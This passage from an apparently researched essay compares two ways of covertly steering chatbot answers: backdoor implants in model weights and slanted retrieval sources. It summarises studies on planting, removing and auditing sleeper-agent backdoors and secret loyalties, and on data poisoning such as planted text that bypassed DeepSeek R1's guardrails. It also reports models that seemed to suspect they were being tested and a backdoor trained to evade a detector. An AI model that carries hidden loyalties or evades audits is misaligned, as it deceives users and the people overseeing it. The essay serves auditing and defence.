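A principal who no longer wants an implant has to remove it from the weights, and the best-known study suggests that this is hard. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. The trigger can be as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026). According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive further training on good examples, training on human preferences, and adversarial training, which deliberately provokes a model's bad behaviour in order to correct it. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers.

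A 2026 study by Kim and colleagues suggests that removal is easier for anyone who knows the trigger. They put six implants into each of two small open models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. One made the model reply "You are stupid!", another made it refuse ordinary requests, and another made it insert a secret key into code. Before the removal treatment, the models gave the planted response to about 99% of prompts that contained the trigger.

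The researchers' method, NEEDLE, needs no further training. It compares the model's internal activity on prompts with and without the trigger, and uses the average difference to identify a pattern of activity that accompanies the implant. It then edits the weights of the middle and later layers so that they no longer produce that pattern. The planted response fell to 1.67% of triggered prompts on Gemma and 5% on Qwen. Further training on clean examples left it at 69% and 65% on average, but results varied widely, with the training working on some implants and failing on others.

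Removing an implant this way can make the model less safe. The implant's direction overlapped with the directions the model used when refusing harmful requests. Removing one of Gemma's implants without protecting refusal raised harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE holds four refusal directions nearly fixed, which cut the rise to 5.8 points. Across all the implants, the average loss of ability on standard tests was below 1%.

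A defender who doesn't know the trigger has a harder task. In January 2026, Forethought listed as an open question whether a defender could plant ten other passwords in a model, train them out, and remove the unknown one along with them. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested much the same idea with a single decoy, planting a known implant on top of an unknown one and then training the known one away.

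Across 115 experiments, planting the decoy erased about 56% of the original implants. In some of the other cases, the old trigger set off the decoy's action instead. Training the decoy away then removed almost all the remaining implants. In models that held two to four implants, the decoy alone erased only 36% of them. Some sign of the original trigger remained in the model's inner layers after the bad behaviour had gone. All the experiments used one model, Qwen3-8B, working as an agent that could send emails, delete files or transfer money, so the same method may not work on a much larger model with a hidden political lean.

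The principal who ordered an implant knows its trigger, so Kim and colleagues' result is the relevant one for him. A developer acting for him might be able to edit out its own implant with fairly little effort, then test and redeploy the model. An always-active slant has no trigger, so NEEDLE would have no pair of prompts to compare. In that case, the developer would more likely restore older weights or retrain the model.

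### When quick reversal is worth less

Some principals want a slant that lasts. One of Forethought's examples of a hidden goal is to advance a person's interests and spread the same loyalty to other powerful AI systems. A retrieval filter is easier to remove. If the operator's head of search leaves, her successor may find the filter and delete it the same afternoon, while an implant stays in place without further help from anyone. The landlords' association, with a vote in two weeks, would value quick reversal, but a state that wanted foreigners to think well of it for the next ten years would want the slant to persist.

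A change that takes effect quickly can also be dated. Promptwatch reported the change in ChatGPT's queries on 10 August, two days after it happened, and Reddit's fall on 18 August. If the tenants' organisations vanished from answers in the week that a property company bought the operator, outsiders could compare the two dates. If the slant ran only until the vote, they could also date the sources' return. Licences or spam filters could explain the disappearance, but they would less easily explain a return just after the vote. This kind of evidence depends on somebody counting how often each source appears, and the counts are much better for Reddit than for a local tenants' group.

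A sudden change in tracking data isn't always real, so a controller could dispute evidence based on one. ChatGPT appeared to send 22% to 57% less traffic to a set of tracked websites from 9 October 2026. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Traffic Drop Appears To Be A Tracking Problem* explains that ChatGPT had stopped labelling some of its links, so visits that still took place were probably counted in another category. Trackers can also disagree about whether a change occurred. Dejan, a search marketing agency, captured 196,692 of OpenAI's background queries and found no change on 8 August in the share restricted to a single website, which was 0.14% for the month. It suspects that its prompts, which differ in style from Promptwatch's, trigger fewer such searches.

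An outsider who plants sources has little control over timing. In one query during the Whatnot test, ChatGPT requested Reddit threads from the past 3,650 days, so a campaign's old posts might keep appearing years after it ended. A controller can also stop using an outsider's sources without warning. Anyone who had spent July planting posts on Reddit would have lost most of their ChatGPT citations by mid-August. Semrush's head of organic and AI visibility suggested that ChatGPT's rebalancing in 2025 had made it more resistant to manipulation. The ability to make changes quickly would help a dishonest controller, but it also helps an honest one respond to an attack.

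### What a search system knows about the user

A search system ordinarily holds information about the person asking, some of which it needs to return useful results. Someone slanting the results could use the same information to choose who receives the slant, whereas an implant can respond only to what appears in the model's input.

| Signal | What the search system may hold | When an implant could respond to it |
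|---|---|---|
| Location | The network address, or an approximate location | If the product writes it into the input, or the user mentions it |
| Language | The language of the question, browser or account | Always for the language of the question |
| Account | The type of subscription, the age of the account, the employer | If the product writes it into the input |
| History | Earlier questions and searches | If they are in the same conversation, or the product adds them as stored memories |
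| Date | The server's clock | If the product writes it into the input, or the question gives it away |

An implant in a model's weights can be made to act only for certain users or requests. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the system prompt included the user's name, location and network address, as it might in many business products. Some of their implants acted only when the location was Reykjavik, or when the address fell in a certain range. Others acted only on requests in Arabic or French, or on those written in a formal style. The researchers planted these with a success rate close to 100% and almost no false alarms. If a product adds personal details to every prompt, any implant in the model can use them.

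Someone has to choose an implant's target before training. If a targeted vote moves to another city, whoever controls the retrieval system can edit a rule, but the principal behind an implant needs a new round of training unless he anticipated the move. An implant has the advantage when the target is a kind of person rather than a place or an account, as when Lamerton and Roger's models picked out users with extreme views. A search system would need an extra program to read the conversation for such signs. A developer with two sets of weights can also have the product do the targeting by sending selected users to the altered copy, where the implant can always be active.

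Publishers can serve different content to different visitors. Websites keep a file that tells crawlers which pages they may collect. In a test that Search Engine Journal's Whatnot article describes, the writer requested Reddit's file several times within a minute from one network address, changing only the name his program gave. Reddit returned the file when the program gave the name of an ordinary browser or OpenAI's search crawler, but refused when it gave the names of two other OpenAI programs or Google's crawler. He concluded that Reddit checks addresses as well as names, so nobody outside OpenAI can see exactly what its crawlers receive. Reddit has a commercial reason to do this because it sells access to its content. The same technique lets a publisher show a crawler a page that readers never see, so a user who opens a cited link may not see the text the model received.

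### Differences between users that nobody planned

Answers vary with the language of the question even when no one has targeted particular users. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues, mostly concerning Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. Seven of the issues were disputes between countries with different languages. For these, the researchers asked the question in both languages, using the seven models that could handle the translations. In 18 of the 49 combinations of model and issue (36.7%), the model took opposite sides in the two languages. GPT-4o mini, for example, favoured Greece in the dispute over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek, and Turkey when asked in Turkish.

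The study mentions no search step, so the differences presumably come from the weights. Alali and colleagues suggest that a question in Turkish makes a model rely more on the Turkish texts in its training data, which more often take Turkey's side. Language was the strongest influence they tested on those seven models. Translation changed a stance in 30 cases, even though they tested it on only 18 of the 24 issues, while a short opposing argument tested on all 24 changed a stance in 27.

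Some of the reversals may be noise. Every model changed sides on at least one issue when the researchers rephrased the English question. The study also used machine translation and had one model classify the others' answers. Whatever the exact rate, the reversals pose a problem for auditors. A chatbot that favours one side in Athens and the other in Istanbul would look like a clear case of regional targeting, but it could behave that way with no slant in its sources. Searching would probably widen the gap, because a query in Greek tends to return Greek pages.

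An auditor with direct access to the model can check whether a slant depends on language by asking the same question in two languages with search switched off. Any difference between the answers didn't come from retrieved sources.

The type of account also matters, because it affects whether the chatbot searches. Ahrefs examined 66.6 million ChatGPT answers to people who used the free version without logging in, and only 14.4% involved a web search. Ahrefs notes that paid and reasoning models search more. The lower rate limits the effect of slanted sources on people using the free version. If 14.4% of their answers on a contested topic involved a search, the gap of 0.698 between opposite slants in the stance-poisoning experiment would shrink to about 0.10 when averaged over all their answers on the topic. The rate for a question about a new rent control proposal may be much higher, since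 Ahrefs drew its questions from every subject and country.

### Why one account is not enough

Careful audits often remove the differences that a targeted slant relies on. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI systems with Google on 1,000 identical questions, without personalisation. All the data were collected in the same period so that changes over time wouldn't distort the comparison. On average, the websites that the AI systems cited overlapped with Google's top ten by only 4.0% to 15.2% on the Jaccard index. The design was right for comparing the systems, but it could not have detected a slant that applied only to logged-in users in one city, even with ten times as many questions.

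To find a targeted slant, an auditor has to question the chatbot as a targeted user would. She might test 20 regions, five languages and six user profiles, such as a logged-out visitor, a new free account, a paying subscriber and an account with a long history of questions about housing, which makes 600 combinations. In the earlier example about rent control, 100 questions were enough to tell a 60–40 split in citations from chance. Asking 100 questions for each combination takes 60,000 answers, compared with 100 for an ordinary audit from one account.

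She could test only some combinations, chosen at random. How many she needs depends on how narrow the slant is.

| Where the slant applies | Combinations affected | Combinations to test for a 95% chance of including one | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 600 | 1 | 100 |
| One region | 30 | 56 | 5,600 |
| One region and one language | 6 | 235 | 23,500 |
| One region, one language and one profile | 1 | 570 | 57,000 |

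The table assumes that every answer involves a search. At the rate Ahrefs found for logged-out users, the auditor would need to ask nearly 700 questions to get 100 answers that involve a search. The table also covers only one point in time. To catch a slant that appears only before a vote, the auditor would need to repeat all 600 combinations every week for a year, which would take about 3.1 million answers.

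Commercial trackers already work on that scale. Ahrefs' September sample alone held 3.8 million answers, though all from the United States. User profiles are harder to supply than volume, because someone has to create the accounts, give them believable histories and connect from the right places. Testing through the API avoids this work but may miss the ranking or personal settings that apply to the public product. The gap between Dejan's and Promptwatch's findings for the same day shows how much results depend on the way outsiders query the chatbot.

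Testing an implant for regional triggers is easier in one respect, because an auditor who can write the model's whole input can type "The user's location is Reykjavik" instead of going there. But the possible triggers have no natural limit, and a list of regions and languages would miss a password or an unusual turn of phrase.

Testing more combinations also produces more false alarms. If the auditor used the usual 5% threshold, about 30 of the 600 combinations would look slanted by chance. Others would look slanted because of language, for the reasons that Alali and colleagues describe. She would do better to compare each combination with others in the same language, rather than with an even split, and to treat a difference as suspicious only if it reappears with new questions.

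## What traces each method leaves

The fifth premise of the argument for slanting is that it leaves no training traces. Blocking the tenants' organisations doesn't change the weights, so nobody will find the block by examining the model. But somebody has to enter the block in the software, so the operator's systems contain a record of it for at least as long as the slant lasts.

An implant can leave evidence in the training data, the developer's training records, the model's behaviour and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Avoiding that evidence helps a manipulator only if investigators could have read it.

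### Training examples and the records of them

An implant usually starts as a set of training examples, and an investigator who has those examples may find the implant without running the model. Lamerton and Roger tested this by mixing the conversations that taught their models the loyalty into larger sets of ordinary conversations. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate how concerning they were from 1 to 5.

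| Planted share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Planted ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Screening found planted examples at every level, but the counts are small. The three samples would contain about 22 planted conversations on average, and the monitor gave its top rating to nine. It gave the same rating to six of roughly 278 ordinary conversations, or about 2%. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. At a 2% false-alarm rate, though, a clean sample of 100 would also produce about two flags, and a million ordinary conversations would produce more than 20,000. Someone would have to read the flagged conversations, although a chatbot that urges violence on a politician's behalf is easy to recognise.

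The auditor also needs a large enough sample. If a share f of the data is planted, she needs to sample about 3/f examples for a 95% chance of including at least one planted example. At 3.125% that is 96, so a sample of 100 was just sufficient. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on threats to American government systems, cites research in which 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If those 250 were in a hypothetical training set of a billion documents, she would need to sample about 12 million for the same 95% chance.

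A more flexible implant may leave more training examples to find. Lamerton and Roger also planted a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase, which worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty they implanted needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. An ordinary political lean might also take many examples, but they would look much less alarming. A polite and accurate argument against rent control wouldn't rate 5 for concern, so an auditor would have to count how many examples took each side.

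None of this is possible if the developer has thrown the data away. Forethought wants AI companies to keep a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into a model, and suggests they keep that material for later audits. It expects audits without such records to be insufficient in the end, though it calls its January 2026 note rough. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend auditable records of which data a developer used and where it came from.

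These records protect a developer from intruders and rogue employees, but they offer less protection against the developer itself, which could train an altered copy outside the record-keeping system. An investigator would notice only by comparing the weights in use with the recorded weights.

An outsider's poisoned examples may be easier to trace because the outsider has to put them somewhere public. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Anyone who knew where to look could in principle inspect and date such text.

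### What questioning can find

Lamerton and Roger's main experiment measures how much an auditor can learn by questioning a model without seeing its data or internals. They planted the loyalty in three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In 200 test conversations per model that met the condition, the three models encouraged the user's extreme plans 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations when the condition was absent, and in at most 1% when the conversation was about a different politician.

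The audit used five fixed techniques, such as asking the model about its loyalties or having it continue a conversation the auditor had started. For each technique, the researchers ran ten prompts three times each on every model. They also varied how much the auditor knew. The counts below combine all five techniques and all three models.

| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
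|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0 of 450 |
| The politician it favours | 21 of 450 |

The best result came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly about its loyalties, which succeeded in five of 30 answers (17%). When the planted examples made up a smaller share of the training data, no technique succeeded more than once in 30 answers, even with the politician's name.

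Because ten prompts per technique is a short test, the researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. They ran it 20 times for each combination of model and amount of information given to the auditor. Petri couldn't reliably tell the altered models from the originals until it was told both the politician and the condition. When it had both, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations. But the smallest original model, which had no loyalty, gave similar answers in 70%, so an apparent hit is weak evidence without an unaltered model for comparison.

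An auditor could test every plausible principal with every plausible condition. With 50 of each and 20 conversations per pair, that would take 50,000 conversations, and Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive even for a moderately broad list. Their result may exaggerate the auditors' difficulty, because the loyalty appeared less reliably in conversations unlike the training ones, so the auditors were partly looking for something that seldom happened.

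Forethought guessed in January 2026 that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's experiment is evidence against that for narrow loyalties. It is weaker evidence about broad loyalties, which worry Forethought most, because an auditor would have many more chances to notice a hidden goal that a model pursued all the time.

An always-active political lean is even easier to detect. Banerjee and Aarne call systematic ideological bias the least concerning way to subvert a model, since standard evaluations catch it fairly easily. If a developer trained a chatbot to oppose rent control, its stance score with search off would reveal the bias.

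A larger experiment measured cases between an open lean and a narrow loyalty. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and avoided disclosing it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and another was scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up.

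An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the tested model. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest, and nobody knows which type a real implant would resemble.

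Black-box audits rely partly on what a model writes while it reasons. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models that make clinical decisions and had an automated auditor look for them. The auditor did better with models whose visible reasoning mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79). An outside auditor loses this evidence if the model's reasoning never mentions the bias or the product hides the reasoning.

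### Reading a model's activations

In their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Lamerton and Roger conclude that data screening and tests of a model's internals are probably needed in addition to questioning the model. The internal tests require the model's files, which usually only the developer has unless it publishes them.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective without telling them what it was. The objective was to exploit flaws in the way training rewards a model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it. According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questioning never exposed the objective under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into recognisable features, could recover it.

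That success may have depended on access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that in the company's earlier auditing games, tools for reading a model's internals worked by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. Anthropic's newer method is meant to work without those examples. The company trains one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from those words alone. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

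Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation led it to put chocolate in every recipe and ask for tips. Without the training data, auditors using the tool's descriptions found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The descriptions can be false, so Anthropic looks for themes across many of them and checks its findings with independent methods. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims but found that training the tool for longer made it worse at some auditing tasks.

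The method also casts some doubt on black-box audits, since a model that recognises an audit could behave well during it. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. In ordinary use, the rate was below 1%.

An investigator who has the model from before and after the suspicious training can compare the two. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through both versions, averaged the differences in activations over the first few words, and converted the result into related words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these included "Culinary". An automated investigator with this information was more than 30 times as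 successful at identifying specific details of the training as one that could only chat with the models.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, don't need the earlier version. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Then they give both models new prompts and measure how far apart they are:

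s(x) = Σ ‖h_l(x) − h′_l(x)‖

For a prompt x, h_l and h′_l are the activations of the suspect and the copy at layer l, one of the model's successive stages of processing, and the sum runs over the layers. The copy has learned the suspect's everyday behaviour but has never been exposed to the trigger, so the score should jump where the suspect does something the copy didn't learn.

Triggered prompts stood out in all eight models with backdoors. One of these models argued for economic redistribution only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. On a related measure that compares the direction of activations, its triggered prompts scored about seven standard deviations above ordinary ones. Prompts that resembled a trigger often stood out too, so an investigator doesn't need to guess the trigger exactly. The researchers once tried to hide a backdoor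 from their own method, and the backdoor then worked at most 48% of the time.

The method worked less well on political censorship in two Chinese models. Prompts on sensitive topics stood out clearly in Qwen 2.5 but barely, if at all, in DeepSeek. Haselhorst and colleagues stress that they can't tell deliberate censorship from other effects of training. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The method also can't find a bias that is always active, because the copy would learn it along with everything else.

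Some training data can also survive in the weights, so deleting the original examples doesn't always destroy the evidence. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that models with backdoors tend to repeat fragments of the examples that planted them, including the trigger, when researchers enter certain formatting markers. Microsoft built a scanner that uses these fragments to list likely triggers, and tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, whereas a political lean would produce varied responses. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak signs of memorised examples.

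Other studies show that a model's internals can confirm an existing suspicion. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Internal features separated prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) located three planted objectives, including promotion of an invented dessert, and suppressing the features it found eliminated the planted behaviour. In both studies, the researchers knew what they had planted.

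These results come largely from models that researchers altered for the purpose. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results from such models vary with how they were trained, and that it's unclear whether the results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces they found reflect the uniformity of the training examples. A real implant might therefore leave fainter traces.

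### Old weights and old searches

Anyone who keeps a copy of a model's weights can examine it again with better tools. The models that Haselhorst and colleagues examined included backdoored ones that other researchers had released in 2024, two years before the method existed. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Thousands of people may hold a copy of a public model. The developer of a private model decides how long to keep old versions and could preserve a clean version after serving an altered one, so an investigator would also need a record of which version each user was served.

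A past search is much harder to recover. If a tenant complains in September about an answer she received in March, the weights may still exist, but the document collection and the ranking software have changed. Asking the same question again won't help much either, because Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's citations drifted far within weeks.

A retrieval log records what the search returned at the time, so nobody has to rebuild the search later. It should include the text as well as the addresses, because web pages change and some sites show crawlers a different version. If an entry took 50 kilobytes, a million answers would fill 50 gigabytes, about a third of the 140 gigabytes that the weights take up. Storage is therefore a weak reason not to keep logs, but privacy is a better one, because queries can include details about the user, such as her diet or her city.

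### The records a slant leaves

The table lists records that a slant may leave. The durations are based on how such systems normally work, and any particular company may keep its records for more or less time.

| Record | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of allowed and blocked sites | The operator, and perhaps the developer if the list arrives with each request | Until someone overwrites it, unless the software keeps old versions | Which sources the controller excluded |
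| System prompt versions | Whoever writes the prompt, and the public if the company publishes it | As long as the company keeps its version history | Written instructions about sources |
| Index snapshots | The search provider | Probably short, since a full copy is large and the index changes constantly | Which pages the search could have found |
| Ranking code | The search provider or operator | Often years, if programmers use version control | Why one page outranked another |
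| Retrieval logs | The operator, and possibly the developer and search provider | As long as company policy and privacy rules allow | What the model received for one answer |
| Staff messages | The company and the people who sent them | Until routine deletion, or longer if a court orders the company to keep them | Who wanted the change and why |
| Saved answers and citations | Users, journalists and tracking firms | Indefinitely, but with many gaps | What users saw |

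Investigators may need several of these records at once. If an operator blocked a tenants' organisation, the retrieval log would show a one-sided set of pages, the block list would show why, and an index snapshot would show whether the search could otherwise have found the organisation's pages. Without the snapshot, the operator could claim that the organisation had published nothing relevant.

The controller holds most of these records and has a motive to delete them. The records are harder to erase when several companies handle the slant. If the operator sends its block list to the developer with each request, the developer will still have a copy after the operator deletes its own, but only if the developer keeps what it receives.

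Unlike the other traces, staff messages can reveal intent. An implant would produce them too, since someone has to ask for it, prepare the data and test the result. One person can add a filter without telling anyone. In that case the only evidence might be the version history, if the software records who made each change.

A chatbot's controller cannot delete the copies of answers that users save. The social network X appears to have systematically deleted Grok's May 2025 replies about South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). By then Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, had documented them, and Gizmodo and CNBC had confirmed the pattern. But saved answers record only what the chatbot displayed. The time of the prompt change came from xAI, which presumably established it from its own records.

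### Grok's answers and its published prompt

After that incident, xAI posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps dated earlier versions. This gave outsiders a lasting record of one part of the system. They still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, though users can compare it with what Grok prints when asked.

The Decoder pointed out that the prompt isn't the only way to influence a chatbot. It cited an episode in April, when Grok stopped naming Musk as a top source of misinformation although xAI maintained that the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suggested that xAI might be adjusting the probabilities of certain outputs or retraining the model. xAI's Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about such methods too.

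If the published prompt really was unchanged, the new answers could have come from the weights, the search results or some later step that alters the output. xAI could test the weights by asking the old and new versions the same question with search off. If both named Musk, the weights weren't responsible, and xAI could check the retrieval logs for March and April to see whether articles critical of him had dropped out of the results. Outsiders had neither the weights nor the logs, so The Decoder could only speculate.

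An instruction can also change a chatbot's answers on subjects its writer may not have had in mind. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the accepted figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of the changed prompt, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. xAI did not say whether the two were connected. An auditor who suspects a broad instruction about rent control could test related subjects, such as eviction law or public housing, for a similar shift.

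### When slanting does involve training

Slanting can involve training a model, although the fifth premise assumes it means changing a setting. Many search systems rank pages partly with a separate neural network that scores how well each page suits a query, and may learn to do so from human ratings or clicks. Training this network to favour landlords' pages is still slanting, because the chatbot's weights stay the same. But it leaves doctored examples, records of a training run and an altered file, which an investigator can examine much as she would for an implant.

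Ranking models are simpler to test than chatbots because they only give scores. An auditor could write 200 pairs of documents, one for rent control and one against, matched for length, quality and relevance. A fair ranker should put the document against rent control first in about 100 pairs. If it did so in 130, the result would be more than four standard errors from an even split. The auditor wouldn't need an index of the web, and could repeat the test years later if the company had kept the model. But none of the studies of activations above examined a ranking model, so it's unknown how well their methods would expose one that favours landlords only in certain cities.

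A slanted ranker doesn't prove that anyone intended the slant. If landlords' pages attract more clicks because they are better designed, the ranker may learn to rank them higher from data that nobody manipulated. The training examples would then show where the slant came from and support the operator's denial.

A developer could instead train the chatbot to trust some sources more than others. This changes the chatbot's weights, so it is an implant if the developer hides it, but it takes effect only when the chatbot searches. The retrieval log would show balanced results even though the answer was slanted. To test for this, an auditor could give the model the same passages twice, swapping the publishers' names the second time. If the answer favoured the same publisher both times, the preference would be in the weights. The auditor would also need to compare the model with an earlier version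 or with its rivals, since ordinary models also favour some sources.

Recent versions of Claude write code to filter search results, and this code can be a further trace. An operator who keeps it can see the rule the model used to drop a page, which they wouldn't learn from a ranking score.

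## Which actors would choose which method

How much these traces matter depends on who does the steering. A developer can delete its own logs, a single employee usually can't, and a foreign propaganda agency has no logs inside the company to delete. The advantages of each method also depend on the actor. Being able to reverse a slant quickly doesn't help someone who can't reach the settings, and an advertiser with a three-month campaign doesn't need an implant that lasts for years.

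The table compares six kinds of actor on four questions and gives the method each would probably choose. The entries are judgements based on how companies usually divide access, so they may not apply to an unusual company.

| Actor | Can they change the weights? | Can they change the retrieval settings? | How long must the influence last? | What would exposure cost them? | Likely method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
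| A developer's leadership | Yes | Yes, in the company's own products | Weeks for a vote, years for a hold on power | Customers, staff, perhaps prosecution | Slanting to shape opinion, an implant to get an AI that acts for them |
| A single insider | Perhaps, if reviewers miss it | Perhaps, and with less work | From days to long after they leave | Their job and career, perhaps prosecution | A changed prompt or filter for a quick result, an implant for a lasting one |
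| An operator using another firm's model | Seldom, unless the model is open or the developer sells further training | Yes | As long as the product or campaign runs | Customers and the contract with the developer | Slanting |
| A government with legal power over the provider | Yes, by ordering the provider | Yes, by ordering the provider | Years | Little at home, more abroad | Both, often openly |
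| A foreign state without access | Only through text that a developer later trains on | No, but it can publish pages for the search to find | Years | Sanctions, which may already apply | Planted sources |
| An advertiser or reputation firm | Only through text that a developer later trains on | No, but it can publish pages for the search to find | The length of a contract | Embarrassment, fines, removal from search results | Planted sources |

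### People who control the product

The leaders of a developer can use either method, so their choice is the fairest test of the claim that manipulators prefer to slant the sources. If they want to move opinion on one issue for a few weeks, slanting suits them well because they can confine it to that issue, stop when they like and blame a supplier. But slanting only works when the chatbot searches, and ChatGPT seldom does for people who haven't logged in. A leader whose users mostly get answers without a search would lose most of the effect, and might accept the extra work of putting a bias in the weights, where it is always active.

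The leaders' motive could be money as well as politics. The Schneier on Security essay *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* warns that AI companies may come to profit from manipulating users on behalf of advertisers and investors. Perplexity began testing advertisements in 2024, Microsoft's Copilot followed a few months later, and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test them in the free version of ChatGPT. Unlike a labelled advertisement, a ranking rule that lifts the pages of paying companies without telling users would be covert, and the AI company could easily defend it as a judgement of relevance. The essay gives no evidence that any company does this, though it mentions widespread speculation among ChatGPT users that they have seen paid placements.

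There is no publicly documented case of a developer's leadership ordering a covert slant or an implant. The two Grok episodes come closest, and xAI blamed one on an employee and the other on the model's own reasoning.

If xAI's account of the employee is true, the incident is also the documented case for the second row, a single insider. An implant would be much harder for one person. An insider may be able to train an altered copy of a model, but must also get it into the product in place of the official one. Large companies usually combine the work of several teams in a new model and test it before release. No insider is publicly known to have managed this at a major developer.

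An insider who wants a lasting effect still has a reason to try an implant, since it could remain after the insider resigns. But a researcher caught tampering with a model would probably never work in the industry again because it is so small, whereas a company that loses customers may win them back.

An operator that rents a model would probably slant the retrieval, because it controls the sources but seldom the weights. Truth Search AI is the nearest documented case, although nobody has confirmed why its source list is narrow. An operator that downloads an open model could train a slant into the weights, but would lose it whenever it switched to a better model.

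### Governments that can give orders

A government with legal power over a provider can demand changes to both the weights and the sources, and doesn't need to hide the changes from its own citizens. International Intrigue's newsletter article *How to poison a chatbot* describes a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex that calls the invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation", and China's DeepSeek, which refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings. It also cites a study in which Chinese chatbots avoided about 36% of political questions and ChatGPT avoided none.

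In *When chatbots become ‘answer engines’*, Mehmeti (2026) describes how her team at a Kosovan research group tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Yandex's Alice on 100 questions about Kosovo, the Western Balkans and other disputed territories. The team entered each question in a new chat and checked the answers for accuracy. Alice refused or evaded most often, but DeepSeek was about as accurate as ChatGPT, so a provider in an authoritarian state doesn't necessarily slant every political subject. According to Volný's Czech report, *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, Alice supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian.

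These studies can't establish which method produced the answers, because training, one-sided sources, a system prompt or a filter on the finished answer could each make a chatbot avoid a question. The steering may not be covert either, since most people who follow Russian politics would expect a Russian company to repeat the official line.

A government that wanted to influence users in other countries through exported models would do better to slant the weights than the retrieval. A foreign company that downloads an open model brings its own search engine and sources, so it inherits any slant in the weights but not in the original provider's retrieval. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes a similar problem. It compared how often models refused to write critical flyers and poems about different jurisdictions, and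 warns that products built on many major models may inadvertently spread some governments' restrictions on speech.

### States that can only publish

A state that doesn't control a chatbot provider can still put text where chatbots will find it. The best-known campaign is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, which the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network at about 150 websites, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a new language model, puts the number of sites at over 190. The sites contain almost no original writing. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), they collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and about 40 of them are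 in Russian, with addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine.

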